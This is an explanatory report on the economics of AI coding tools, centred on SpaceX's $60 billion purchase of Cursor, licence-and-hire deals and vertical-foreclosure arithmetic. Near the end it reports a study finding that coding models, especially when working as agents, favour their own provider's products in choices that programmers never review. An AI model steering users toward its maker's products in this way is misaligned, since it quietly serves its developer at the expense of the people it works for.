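# Acquisitions and Cross-Investment among AI Developer Tools and Frontier Labs

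## How AI coding tools are supplied and who owns them

AI coding tools are programs that use a large language model to develop software. The simpler ones finish a line as the programmer types it. The newer ones, called agents, take a whole task, edit the files and run the tests. Every such tool relies on at least one lab, a company that trains the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026. Labs sell their models to independent toolmakers and also make their own tools, and over the past year or so they have been buying toolmakers. The largest of these deals is SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a code editor, which closed on 14 August 2026. Labs also rent computers from competitors, so two firms can be each other's supplier, customer and rival at the same time.

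On 30 November 2026 SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build", after its Grok models. Until then Grok Build had been a separate SpaceX tool that ran in the terminal, the text window where programmers type commands. That older tool is now the terminal companion to the renamed desktop editor, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与SpaceX达成协议，前者AI模型将接入Grok Build* (2026), and the editor still offers other companies' models.

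### One request, from the screen to the data centre

When a programmer opens Grok Build, picks one of OpenAI's models and types that the login test is failing, the tool adds its own standing instructions, the files that look relevant, and a list of actions available to the model, such as opening another file or running a command. Engineers call this software around the model the harness. The harness sends all of this to OpenAI's API, the paid interface through which one program calls a model, and gets back either an answer or a request for an action. If the request is for the test file, the harness opens it, adds the contents to what it has already sent and calls the API again. A modest repair can take ten or more of these rounds.

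Labs charge for this traffic by the token, a fragment of text usually a little shorter than a word. For Grok 4.6, which Cursor and SpaceX released together in August, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* gives a starting price of $2 per million tokens sent and $6 per million received. Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that logs changes to product documentation, lists a third price of $0.50, which by industry convention applies to input that the server has recently processed and kept. Suppose the harness makes ten calls, each sending 40,000 tokens and receiving 1,000. At full price, the input costs 80 cents and the output 6 cents. If the server has kept nine-tenths of the input, the total drops to about 32 cents. In both cases, most of the bill is for input, and the harness, not the model, determines how much to send.

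Programmers pay the toolmaker for a subscription that includes some usage, then pay metered charges beyond it. If another company owns the model, the toolmaker pays that company, and large toolmakers do so under private terms. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* describes a custom contract with Cursor at the end of nearly four years of supply. A toolmaker that uses its own model keeps the money, and Cursor's pricing favors its own models. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026) recorded in July a separate pool of included usage for these models. Its August entry says they are exempt from a "Cursor Token Rate", apparently a per-token surcharge that Cursor adds to other models.

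Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how a lab spends its share. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus that US law requires before a share listing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the filing that first-half revenue was $16.28 billion, about 80% of it from business customers who pay by consumption. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, or on average roughly 15 cents of each dollar of revenue. Computing for research and future models cost another $9.7 billion, about 60 cents of each dollar and four times as much as serving customers.

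The last payment goes to whoever owns the machines. Anthropic runs its models largely in data centres that belong to cloud companies, and Kahn reports that it has promised at least $389.9 billion in future purchases to just four suppliers: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX's AI unit. (Some suppliers are shareholders too; the prospectus describes a class of non-voting shares that belongs mainly to "strategic business partners".)

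SpaceX therefore sells coding tools and also rents computers to Anthropic, whose models those tools offer. A programmer who picks Anthropic's Claude in Grok Build pays SpaceX, SpaceX pays Anthropic, and Anthropic pays SpaceX for computers, though an outsider cannot tell whose machines answered a given request. The rental business is probably much larger than the coding tools business. The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO* put SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google at roughly $26 billion a year, or $6.5 billion a quarter at the full rate, and Cursor's business revenue at about $2.6 billion a year. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that leases, Cursor and Grok together brought SpaceX $7.6 billion of AI revenue in the third quarter.

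Some routes leave out one of these payments. In a bring-your-own-key arrangement, the programmer opens an account with the lab, connects it to the tool and pays the lab directly at standard prices. A company can also reach Claude through a cloud platform such as Amazon Bedrock, paying Amazon, which keeps a share, according to the investment researchers at Sacra. The chain is shortest when the lab supplies its own tool. Before the merger, SpaceX's terminal tool came with a consumer subscription of $30 or $40 a month, according to Amplifying, a site that tracks coding agents, while automated use was billed to an API account at the ordinary token price.

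### Why labs supply tools that compete with their own

Anthropic sells Claude to Grok Build, which competes with Anthropic's own Claude Code for programmers. The most obvious reason is the size of the customer. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from the second quarter, put Claude Code's recurring revenue at $2.5 billion a year, about the same as the figure The Next Web gave for Cursor in June. These annualised figures come from different sources and do not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that the rival tool had about as much revenue as Anthropic's own. Part of what the rival tool's customers paid was for models.

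Refusing to sell would not necessarily bring those programmers over, either. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, observes that developers chose Cursor partly because it seemed neutral about which model powered it. If one lab's model is missing, a developer who values that neutrality can switch to another model in the same tool, and the revenue then goes to another lab. A lab in Anthropic's position also has an incentive to sell because it owes much of its computing bill whether or not anyone uses the capacity, and sales through a competitor's tool help cover that bill.

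Labs also have reasons to withdraw their models from outside coding tools. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argues that a lab gains by tuning its model and its harness together, as OpenAI does with Codex, and that a popular outside harness for the same model weakens the case for the lab's own. It also cites the risk of distillation, or training one model on another's answers. A coding tool collects long, structured records of a model at work, and those records become much more valuable once the tool's owner trains a competing model. OpenAI raised a similar concern when it told SpaceX in August that it meant to stop supplying Cursor, a decision it reversed on 2 December.

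IDC calls Anthropic's need for SpaceX's computers a plausible reason that it kept supplying Cursor after the sale. In support, IDC notes that Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, when OpenAI moved to buy Windsurf. This comparison is weak evidence because the two cases also differ in the buyer, the size of the tool and the year, any of which might explain why Anthropic treated them differently.

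### The vocabulary of competition

Competition law distinguishes horizontal mergers, which join sellers of rival products, from vertical mergers, which join a supplier with its customer. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor was both. SpaceX already had a coding tool, so the purchase combined two competitors, but the overlap was slight. In mid-July, Amplifying ranked the old Grok Build 34th of the 35 tools in its index, though that ranking may have been too low because it came within about a day of SpaceX publishing the code. The vertical side matters far more, because a company that trains models now owns one of the main places where programmers choose between models. A vertical merger removes no competitor by itself, so any harm comes from the terms on which the merged company then deals with everyone else.

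Those terms matter most when the company has market power, the ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing so many customers that doing so becomes unprofitable. Analysts often start from market share, which records what customers have chosen, but market power depends on what they would do after a price rise. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of enterprise coding at 54%, but the evidence on how customers would respond suggests that Anthropic's market power is limited. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it may have to cut token prices, Kahn reports, and many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that some organisations have already pulled back from Claude Code because of its running costs.

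Foreclosure means denying rivals something they need, or offering it on worse terms. Anthropic's purchase of Stainless in May 2026 is a small, clear example of what lawyers call input foreclosure. Stainless made software that generates SDKs, the libraries through which programmers call an API, and OpenAI and Google had both used it, according to Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Just Bought a Developer Tool Used by OpenAI, Google*. Anthropic announced that it would wind down the hosted products. Existing customers may keep and modify the libraries they have already generated, but must now maintain the code by hand or find another generator. Customer foreclosure means blocking a rival's route to buyers. SpaceX would be practising it if it dropped other labs' models from Grok Build's menu or made them hard to find there. Grok Build still offers OpenAI's entire GPT-6 family, according to Constantin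 (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

Whether foreclosure works depends a good deal on how many suppliers each customer already uses. Economists call using several competing products at once multi-homing, and with coding tools it happens at two levels. A programmer can use Claude and a GPT model inside one editor, or use separate tools such as Grok Build and Claude Code side by side. Only the first arrangement depends on the editor's owner and the labs continuing to do business with each other.

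Switching costs are the money, time and lost work involved in changing supplier. They are close to zero between models offered in the same tool, apart from relearning which prompts work, but can be large between tools. PitchBook argues that companies have built Claude Code so deeply into their compliance procedures and the automated pipelines that test and release their software that they do not switch when a better model is available elsewhere. The note gives no measurements to support this. If PitchBook is right, customers are less likely to leave a tool than a model, which alone would give a lab a reason to own a tool.

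### Who owns which tool in December 2026

The table is current as of the first week of December 2026. The purchases column is a minimum and leaves out companies whose products are not mainly for programmers.

| Owner | Own coding tools | Developer-tool companies bought | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (lab) | Grok Build, both the editor that was Cursor and the terminal tool | Anysphere, maker of Cursor (agreed June 2026, closed 14 August 2026); with it Graphite, which Cursor had announced on 19 December 2025 | Company announcements: Cursor (2026); securities filing, in The Next Web |
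| Anthropic (lab) | Claude Code | Bun (December 2025); Stainless (announced 18 May 2026) | Company statements, in Abdullahi |
| OpenAI (lab) | Codex | Astral (announced 19 March 2026) | Company statement, in the press |
| Google (lab) | Antigravity, Jules | Windsurf's technology under licence, and its leaders as employees (July 2025); not a purchase | Press and analysts |
| Microsoft | GitHub Copilot | GitHub (2018) | Press and analysts |
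| Cognition | Devin | Windsurf, the remaining company (July 2025) | IDC, for Devin in September 2026 |

The SpaceX row is the best supported, with a securities filing and Cursor's own notice that the sale was complete. Cursor bought Graphite, a code-review tool, as an independent company, and eight months later the sale of Cursor brought Graphite under a lab's ownership. OpenAI's purchase of Astral, which makes tools for the Python programming language, is less certain. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Acquire Startup Astral, Expanding Push Into Coding* (2026) reported the announcement and the plan for the team to join Codex, but the deal had not closed, and in May Abdullahi still called the acquisition "reported". Abdullahi counts four Anthropic purchases in roughly six months, including two that the table omits, Vercept and Coefficient Bio.

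Whether Microsoft counts as a lab depends on the definition. In June, Fortune (2026) listed its GitHub Copilot with Claude Code, Codex and Google's Jules as the rivals that SpaceX hoped to catch by buying Cursor. Microsoft also rents computers to Anthropic. Copilot is a tool that no lab owns only if a lab is defined narrowly, as a company whose own models compete at the frontier. Under a wider definition, Devin is the only tool in the table that still isn't owned by a lab. Before August, Cursor would have been the obvious example of such a tool.

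## The ways model developers take over tool makers

SpaceX signed a contract in April 2026 that gave it the right to buy Cursor, and it had bought the company by August. A year earlier, Google had licensed the technology of Windsurf, a rival editor, and hired its leaders, and another start-up had bought what was left. The two cases cover the usual forms of takeover in this industry: purchase, option to purchase, and licensing combined with hiring.

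### Purchase

In a purchase, the buyer acquires all of a company's shares, and with them everything the company has, including its code, customer contracts, employees, cash and debts. Garfinkle (2026), in *SpaceX’s IPO filing is full of surprises*, reported that Cursor ended its fiscal year with $3.1 billion of assets, $2.7 billion of it in cash, against about $550 million of liabilities. So roughly $57.5 billion of the $60 billion price was for the business itself. SpaceX also got the companies that Cursor had bought, including Graphite and Firetiger. Cursor announced the Firetiger acquisition on 13 August, one day before SpaceX's purchase of Cursor closed.

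American buyers often take over a company by merging a shell company into it. SpaceX's shell was X67 Inc., The Next Web reported from the June filing. X67 merged into Anysphere, Cursor's legal entity, which survived as SpaceX's wholly owned subsidiary. The advantage is that Anysphere remains the same legal person, so its contracts generally continue without anyone signing them again. The main exception is a contract with a change-of-control clause, which lets one party leave when the other gets a new owner. Such clauses matter a good deal to a tool that runs on other companies' models.

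Customers may therefore notice no change on the day a deal closes, but they have no say in what the new owner does later. When its deal closed, Cursor announced no change of leadership and no product commitment beyond the newly released Grok 4.6, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. An owner can keep a product running for years or shut it down quickly, as Anthropic did with Stainless's hosted tools.

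### An option with a price for refusing

SpaceX and Cursor were doing business before either mentioned a sale. In mid-April, xAI began renting tens of thousands of chips to Cursor for training its next model, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX secures option to buy AI coding startup Cursor for $60B*. On 19 April the companies signed two contracts, whose main terms appear in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the version of its share prospectus filed on 3 June. Under the compute agreement, SpaceX would supply Cursor with computing power and the two would work together on models, including Grok. The option agreement gave SpaceX the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion.

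SpaceX announced two days later that it could either buy Cursor later in the year or pay $10 billion for the companies' work together, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) reported. Based on the prospectus, the $10 billion looks more like the cost of abandoning the purchase. It consisted of a $1.5 billion charge for ending the option and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee" under the compute agreement. Cursor was entitled to both if SpaceX ended the option agreement, or if Cursor ended it because of a material breach by SpaceX.

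The buyer of an ordinary option pays for it upfront, but SpaceX would owe most of the cost of its option only if it declined to buy Cursor. By the summer, it would have to choose between paying $60 billion for Cursor and paying $10 billion without getting the company. Buying was therefore the better choice if SpaceX valued Cursor at more than $50 billion. Other investors already valued the company at close to that amount, since Cursor had been in talks in April to raise $2 billion at a valuation above $50 billion.

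In return, Cursor accepted exclusivity obligations and gave up any gain from its value rising above $60 billion. That price was about twice the company's $29.3 billion valuation in November 2025, but Cursor kept growing. Amplifying put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion in February and $4 billion in June. On those figures, the price fell from thirty times revenue to fifteen while the option was open, which benefited SpaceX.

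In April, SpaceX took an option to buy Cursor instead of buying it immediately. Doolpa's *SpaceX Strikes $60B Option Deal to Acquire Cursor* (2026) gives two reasons. An immediate purchase would have forced SpaceX to amend the confidential financial filings for its initial public offering (IPO), and after the IPO it could pay in publicly traded shares. The accounts support the second reason. At the end of March SpaceX held about $23.7 billion in cash and marketable securities and owed $29.1 billion, so it could not have paid $60 billion from its own funds. It could have offered shares before the IPO, but the contract would have priced them at SpaceX's latest quarterly valuation instead of a public market price.

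### From option to ownership

In May, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Is Planning to Buy Startup Cursor 30 Days After IPO* (2026) reported that SpaceX expected to buy Cursor about a month after it began trading, but the companies announced a binding merger agreement on 16 June, only days after the IPO. The prospectus had described an option window opening seven trading days after the IPO, so the two sides apparently agreed to act early. Benzinga's *Why Did SpaceX Buy Cursor?* notes that SpaceX had exercised the option before signing the merger agreement. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to a regulatory filing reported in Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

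The contract fixed the price at $60 billion but not the number of shares, which SpaceX would calculate from its average closing share price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before the deal closed. In June, Fortune (2026) calculated that this would come to about 312 million shares at that day's price of roughly $192. By August the share price had fallen, and SpaceX issued about 389.29 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. That number implies an average price of about $154.

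| SpaceX share price | Shares needed for $60 billion | Portion of SpaceX after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| $135 (expected IPO price) | 444 million | 3.3% |
| About $192 (mid-June) | 312 million | 2.3% |
| About $154 (closing average) | 389 million | 2.9% |

The last column is based on the roughly 13.08 billion shares SpaceX expected to have after its IPO, excluding any extra shares for the underwriters.

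Until the closing, SpaceX's existing shareholders carried the risk of a falling share price. Because the price dropped between June and August, SpaceX had to issue about 77 million more shares. After the closing, Cursor's former owners carried that risk, and each $1 change in the share price now changes the value of their shares by $389 million. At $141.47, about where SpaceX traded in late August, those shares were worth about $55.1 billion, nearly $5 billion less than the headline price. The former owners could not necessarily sell at once, because the merger agreement contained lock-up provisions and resale limits, according to Benzinga.

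SpaceX's high share price makes the Cursor deal cheaper for its shareholders only if the market overvalues SpaceX, in which case Cursor's owners accepted overpriced shares. If the market prices SpaceX correctly, its shareholders give up $60 billion of their company whether it issues 312 million shares or 444 million. Some commentators argued that the high share price made Cursor cheap. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX's $60 Billion Cursor Deal Comes With a Twist* quotes Franco Granda, a PitchBook analyst, as saying that "the higher the stock runs, the cheaper the deal feels".

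SpaceX could pay in shares without much reducing the voting power of Elon Musk, who runs the company. Cursor's owners received Class A shares, which carry one vote each, while Class B shares, most of which Musk holds, carry ten. On the prospectus figures, the new shares came to nearly 3% of the company but only about 0.6% of the votes. Musk's voting power would have fallen by about half a percentage point, from 82.4%.

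When the deal closed, Cursor's investors, who included Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive Capital and Accel, exchanged shares in a private start-up for shares in a listed company. Before the merger agreement, some employees who owned shares had signed what the filing calls "Revest Agreements" with SpaceX and Anysphere. Under a typical contract of this kind, an employee who already owns shares outright agrees to earn back part of them, or part of the payment for them, by staying for a set time, and loses the unearned part by leaving early. Such terms usually mean the buyer thinks the company would be worth less without its staff.

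### Licence-and-hire: the division of Windsurf

A lab that mainly wants a start-up's people and know-how can get them without buying the company. It pays the start-up a lump sum to license its technology, normally on non-exclusive terms so that the start-up can keep using it, and hires the founders and selected engineers. The start-up passes much of the fee to its shareholders and carries on with its remaining staff and customers. The lab does not take on the start-up's customers or debts, and the deal may avoid the merger review that a purchase of the same size would face.

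In May 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion, according to press reports. The deal was still unfinished when OpenAI's exclusivity period expired in July. Reporters attributed this partly to Microsoft, which had contractual rights to OpenAI's technology and sold a competing tool, GitHub Copilot. OpenAI reportedly did not want Microsoft to get Windsurf's technology through those rights.

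On 11 July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of the research staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to part of the company's technology. Google paid a reported $2.4 billion and acquired no stake in Windsurf, which kept its product, brand, business customers and about 250 employees. Three days later Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, announced that it would buy the remaining company. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* also records that sale.

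The money was distributed very unevenly. According to later press reports, about half of Google's payment went to Windsurf's investors and the other half to pay packages for the roughly forty people Google hired. Many of the remaining employees, particularly recent recruits, stood to get little or nothing until Cognition bought the company and promised all of them a share of the proceeds. Cognition also waived the waiting periods on their shares. A few weeks later, it laid off about thirty people and offered the rest money to leave. In a licence-and-hire deal, an employee's payout depends heavily on whether the lab wants to hire them, whereas in an ordinary purchase all shareholders are paid under one agreement.

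Customers could still use the editor, even though the company behind it lost its leaders and was sold within a single weekend. Google did not seek those customers. It put the people it hired to work on its own coding products, and in November 2025 it released Antigravity, an editor built around agents.

According to press reports, Cognition paid about $250 million for Windsurf, roughly a tenth of what Google had paid for its leaders and know-how. The price gap exaggerates how much more the leaders and know-how were worth than the product and customers, because part of Google's money was pay for future work and Cognition was buying from a company in an emergency. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that Google, which already had models and a sales force, valued the team far more than the business.

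### What the buyers wanted

SpaceX had more reason than Google to want customers. In the first quarter of 2026 its AI division, which includes the social network X, had revenue of $818 million and an operating loss of $2.47 billion, according to the prospectus. Cursor's annualised revenue of $4 billion comes to about $1 billion a quarter, more than the whole division's revenue. Cursor also had the corporate customers that xAI lacked. Fortune reported that 67% of the Fortune 500 used its tools, though Amplifying recorded Cursor's own figure in June as 60%. Cursor did not keep all of its revenue, because it paid other labs for many of the models it offered. SpaceX stood to gain more if those customers moved to Grok, and it told investors that the collaboration could expand distribution of its own models.

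In its prospectus, SpaceX explained usage data at greater length than any other motive for buying Cursor. It wrote that programmers' prompts, repeated corrections and decisions about how to structure software would improve the training of Grok. Coding data suits this purpose because a computer can often check the result by running the program and its tests. A prospectus is written partly to sell shares, so such statements should be treated with some caution. But the motive is credible because the companies agreed to improve models together four months before SpaceX owned Cursor.

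A PitchBook (2026) note called the April deal a "clear admission" that xAI was well behind the other frontier labs. Its analysts argued that if xAI's own models had been competitive, SpaceX would not have needed to pay between $10 billion and $60 billion for an outside team to train coding models on its computers. They also pointed to the departure of xAI's founders. On this view, SpaceX was buying staff as much as customers, which fits the Revest Agreements. That probably does not explain the whole price, since a lab that wanted only the team could have tried a licence-and-hire deal, as Google did.

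Spare computing power is a weaker explanation for SpaceX's decision to buy Cursor. SpaceX had about one gigawatt of data-centre capacity and expected Cursor to bring it steady demand. Yet in May, before it exercised its option to buy Cursor, it rented about 325,000 GPUs to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month once capacity had ramped up. It could evidently find customers for its capacity without buying a toolmaker. Owning Cursor does offer some protection against losing Anthropic's business, since either side can end that contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

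### Why Cursor agreed

Cursor's largest difficulty was that its suppliers had become competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and Sacra estimates that Claude Code had overtaken Cursor in annualised revenue by late that year. Every request Cursor sent to Claude brought revenue to Anthropic, its strongest rival. According to Sacra, Cursor declared a state of emergency and prioritised training its own model.

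Cursor had already begun to reduce this dependence with Composer, a family of coding models it built on open models from Moonshot, a Chinese lab. Cursor said a shortage of computing power was holding back the training, Analytics Insight reported. At the rate Anthropic pays SpaceX, the $2 billion Cursor was trying to raise would have rented a comparable quantity of chips for less than two months. SpaceX was offering access to Colossus, a supercomputer it described as equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Quartz (2026).

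Cursor did not necessarily have to sell. Its revenue doubled between February and June while it still relied on other labs, it had $2.7 billion in cash at the end of its fiscal year, and investors were willing to give it more. Microsoft had also reportedly considered buying it. The better explanation is that Cursor's managers doubted that growth built on rivals' models would remain profitable, and that SpaceX offered both a high price and a way for Cursor to train its own models. They made the decision to sell in April, and after that SpaceX largely controlled whether the sale went ahead.

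Cursor still depended on other suppliers after joining a lab, because many of its customers wanted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Joining a lab also gave those suppliers a new reason to refuse to serve it, as Windsurf had found in 2025 when Anthropic restricted its access to Claude during OpenAI's bid. The $10 billion in the April contracts protected Cursor if SpaceX backed out, but didn't cover the loss of a model supplier.

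## When an owner gains by shutting out rivals

A lab that refuses to supply its model to a rival coding tool loses sales, so it gains only if enough of the rival's users switch to the lab's own tool to keep using the model. Competition economists estimate this with a method called vertical arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to a tool owner considering dropping other labs' models.

### The lab's decision to supply

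Let m be the lab's monthly profit on a person who uses its model through a rival tool, and M its monthly profit on a person who uses its own tool. Profit here means revenue minus the cost of serving that person. M is normally larger because it includes profit on the tool as well as on the model.

If the lab withdraws its model, a share d of those users moves to the lab's own tool. A share k stays with the rival tool but keeps paying the lab through a bring-your-own-key account. The rest choose another lab's model or a third company's tool. Withdrawal pays when

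dM + km > m, or equivalently d > (1 − k)m/M.

As an invented example, m is $6, M is $15, and 1,000 people use the model through the rival tool, so supplying them earns the lab $6,000 a month. If nobody uses bring-your-own-key, the lab breaks even on withdrawing when 400 of them, or 40%, move to its own tool, because 400 × $15 is also $6,000. If a quarter of the users keep paying through their own accounts, they bring in $1,500, and the break-even falls to 300 users, or 30%. Bring-your-own-key therefore softens a withdrawal for programmers but also reduces the revenue the lab loses by withdrawing. The lab may even earn more than $6 on each of these users, since they pay standard prices while large toolmakers negotiate their own.

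The hardest number to estimate is d, which economists call diversion. It should count only people who add spending on the lab's tool, so a programmer who already pays for both tools contributes little. When the European Commission reviewed the purchase of Bonnier Broadcasting by Telia, a Nordic telecoms company, it could rely on internal forecasts of how many customers would leave after a blackout, according to *Analyzing Vertical Mergers* (2020). Without such documents, an authority can look at how customers reacted to past price rises or interruptions, or try to infer their behavior from profit margins. It also has to allow for customers who keep the rival product and accept a substitute input, which is very easy in a coding tool because the other models are in the same menu.

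*Up the Stack* argues that competition between labs will push the price of using a model down towards the cost of producing tokens, and that labs will look for lasting profit in applications and in the costs of switching away from them. If that lowered m from $6 to $3 in the example, the break-even without bring-your-own-key would drop to 20%. But competition also gives the rival's users good replacements, so fewer of them would move.

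*Vertical mergers without foreclosure* (Kadner-Graziano, 2024) shows that a supplier that can freely set its price to one of several competing customers earns more dollars per unit than that customer does. If the lab's own tool has the same price and costs as the rival's, M must then be less than twice m, so the lab needs more than half the rival's users to move to its tool to break even. The invented $6 and $15 don't fit this pattern. They describe a lab whose price to rivals is already low, most likely because toolmakers can buy a similar model elsewhere. The rival's users are then unlikely to change tools to keep the model. Low break-evens and high diversion probably occur together only in special cases, such as when a long contract fixes a low price for a model with no close substitute.

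Anthropic's accounts also suggest that M may not be much larger than m. Anthropic spends only about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on serving customers, so before research costs it probably keeps most of what toolmakers pay. A heavy user on a flat subscription to Claude Code could well be less profitable for Anthropic than the same person paying for tokens through another company's tool.

### Worse service instead of no service

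A lab can also keep selling to rivals and serve them badly, with slower responses, shorter limits on how much text the model accepts, or missing features. It has the contractual power to go further: Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* notes that every major model provider has a policy allowing it to disconnect developers of competing applications. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when a single lab that sells model access and runs its own application would give rivals worse service than it gives itself. In his model, it does so when

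α · m<sub>U</sub> · s<sub>U</sub> · [(1 − s<sub>U</sub>) + s] > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is the profit from winning customers. Here α is the share of an application's quality that comes from the model, m<sub>U</sub> is the lab's margin on its own application, s<sub>U</sub> is that application's market share, and s is the market share of each rival. The right side is the revenue the lab loses when rivals leave. It depends on the price of model access (p), the probability that a rival is active (ρ), how strongly that probability responds to service quality (η), and that quality (q).

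A lab therefore has more reason to discriminate when its own application earns a larger margin, and less when its access price is higher. M and m have similar effects in the simpler calculation. For coding tools, the most important number is probably η, which covers rivals that move their traffic to another lab as well as those that close. Besanson sets η at 0.5 by judgment and concedes that software for switching between models weakens the incentive to discriminate. η should be much higher for an editor like Grok Build, where switching takes seconds.

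Besanson's numerical results deserve little weight. He reports a quality gap of about 0.27 for Google on a scale from 0 to 1, but his formula gives at most about 0.08 with his inputs for Google, whatever the market shares are. The direction of the effects is more reliable because it follows from the trade-off itself. Besanson argues that Anthropic has the most reason to discriminate in coding agents, since Claude Code competes with tools that run on Claude, though he found no public evidence that it was doing so as of April 2026.

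The incentive can grow over time. In an extension of the economic model, a lab first treats toolmakers well to attract them, and they pay to build their products around its AI model. Once replacing that model has become expensive, the lab lowers the quality until staying is only just better than leaving. This requires high switching costs for the toolmaker, even if a programmer can easily choose another model from a menu. A toolmaker that has tuned its harness to several models is much less vulnerable.

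### The tool owner's decision to carry rival models

SpaceX faces the opposite choice with Grok Build. Suppose a tool owner earns r on each user of another lab's model and would earn w if that user switched to its own model. Usually w is larger because the owner no longer pays the other lab. If the owner drops rival models, it loses some of their users and earns w on each one who stays. It gains if the share that leaves is smaller than 1 − r/w.

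With invented figures of $8 for r and $12 for w, the limit is one third. Nine hundred users of rival models earn the owner $7,200 a month, and if 300 leave, the remaining 600 earn it the same amount at $12 each. The limit depends heavily on how good the owner's model is. If the owner has to cut prices to persuade people to use it, and w falls to $9, the limit drops to one ninth.

Dropping rivals' models is even riskier when programmers use several models. Suppose each of these programmers also earns the owner $2 a month by using its own model for some tasks. The owner also loses that $2 when one of them leaves, so the limit falls from 33% to about 29%. Many developers chose Cursor because it seemed neutral between models, so the share that would leave is probably high. SpaceX's decision to keep offering OpenAI's models is consistent with a high share, although it does not show what share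 SpaceX itself expects.

Steering users toward an owner's products is less risky than dropping rivals' models, because fewer users notice. Besanson finds that a company that chooses tools for its users favors its own tools more when its margin is higher, when users pay less attention, and when outsiders cannot easily observe the choice. Competition can still limit this favoritism. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI's success, yet between September 2025 and March 2026 it added Claude to several of its Copilot products, which Besanson attributes to competitive pressure and regulatory scrutiny.

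Steering can also reach the software that programmers build. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured whether models writing code favor the products of the company that made them, or of its affiliates. The bias was larger when the models worked as agents than when they answered directly:

| Model | Bias when answering directly | Bias when working as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
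| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −4.5 points | +16.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.5 points | +6.9 points |

The results do not show that anyone intended the bias. It could come from training data that contains a lot of the provider's own documentation. But an agent makes many small choices that a programmer never reviews, and a company that owns both the model and the tool has less reason to correct them.

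### Why a merger can lower prices

When a lab and a toolmaker each add a profit margin, the customer pays both. Economists call this double marginalization, and a merger can remove it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool would have 100,000 users if it were free and would lose 1,000 of them for every dollar added to its monthly price. Serving each user costs the lab $20 a month, and the toolmaker's only cost is what it pays the lab.

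| | Separate companies | Merged company |
|---|---|---|
| Price the lab charges the toolmaker | $60 | none |
| Price the user pays | $80 | $60 |
| Users | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Monthly profit of both together | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |

The toolmaker sets its price without considering that each lost user also costs the lab $40. The merged company takes that loss into account and charges less, which leaves both it and its customers better off. Model prices can have this kind of effect. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) shows in a theoretical model that usage fees set by an AI supplier with market power raise its business customers' costs.

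A merger adds no such benefit if the companies can remove the double margin by contract. A toolmaker could pay a lab a fixed sum and then buy tokens at cost, and would then charge $60 without a merger. Large toolmakers negotiate custom terms with labs, so some of the gain may already exist. The benefit also applies only to the owner's models. SpaceX can remove the second margin on Grok, but Grok Build still pays OpenAI's and Anthropic's margins when it uses their models.

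A separate argument for merging is that the model and the tool may fit together better. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study a toolmaker that adapts a lab's model to its product and learns from doing so, which makes adapting the same model cheaper later, when a second lab has appeared. If the first lab and the toolmaker merge, the toolmaker no longer pays a licence fee, so it does more adaptation and learns more. But in the main version of their economic model, the merged company must use its own lab's AI model, even when the second lab's would be cheaper to adapt.

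The merger raises the two companies' joint profit, consumer benefit and total welfare when experience with one model is valuable enough, but it can lower all three when that experience matters little. Any loss is smaller if the merged company can use the newcomer's model for some of its work, an arrangement closer to what Grok Build does now. However, Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying model fixed, so they leave out the gain SpaceX expected from training on Cursor's usage data.

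### Can a monopolist gain by extending its monopoly?

From the 1950s, economists and lawyers of the Chicago School argued that a monopolist has nothing to gain from taking over the next stage of its industry. In the example above, suppose many identical tools compete until none makes a profit. The lab can charge them $60 per user, the tools pass on that price, and 40,000 people subscribe. The lab earns $1.6 million, the most a merged company could earn. Buying one tool and shutting out the others would add nothing, so if the lab buys a tool, it must expect to run it better.

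This argument holds only if the lab has a monopoly, and no lab does. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, and found that the leading models change often and that no single model dominates across uses. A lab without a monopoly cannot collect the whole profit through its token price, so it might earn more by owning a tool. Its weaker position also limits the harm it can do by refusing to sell.

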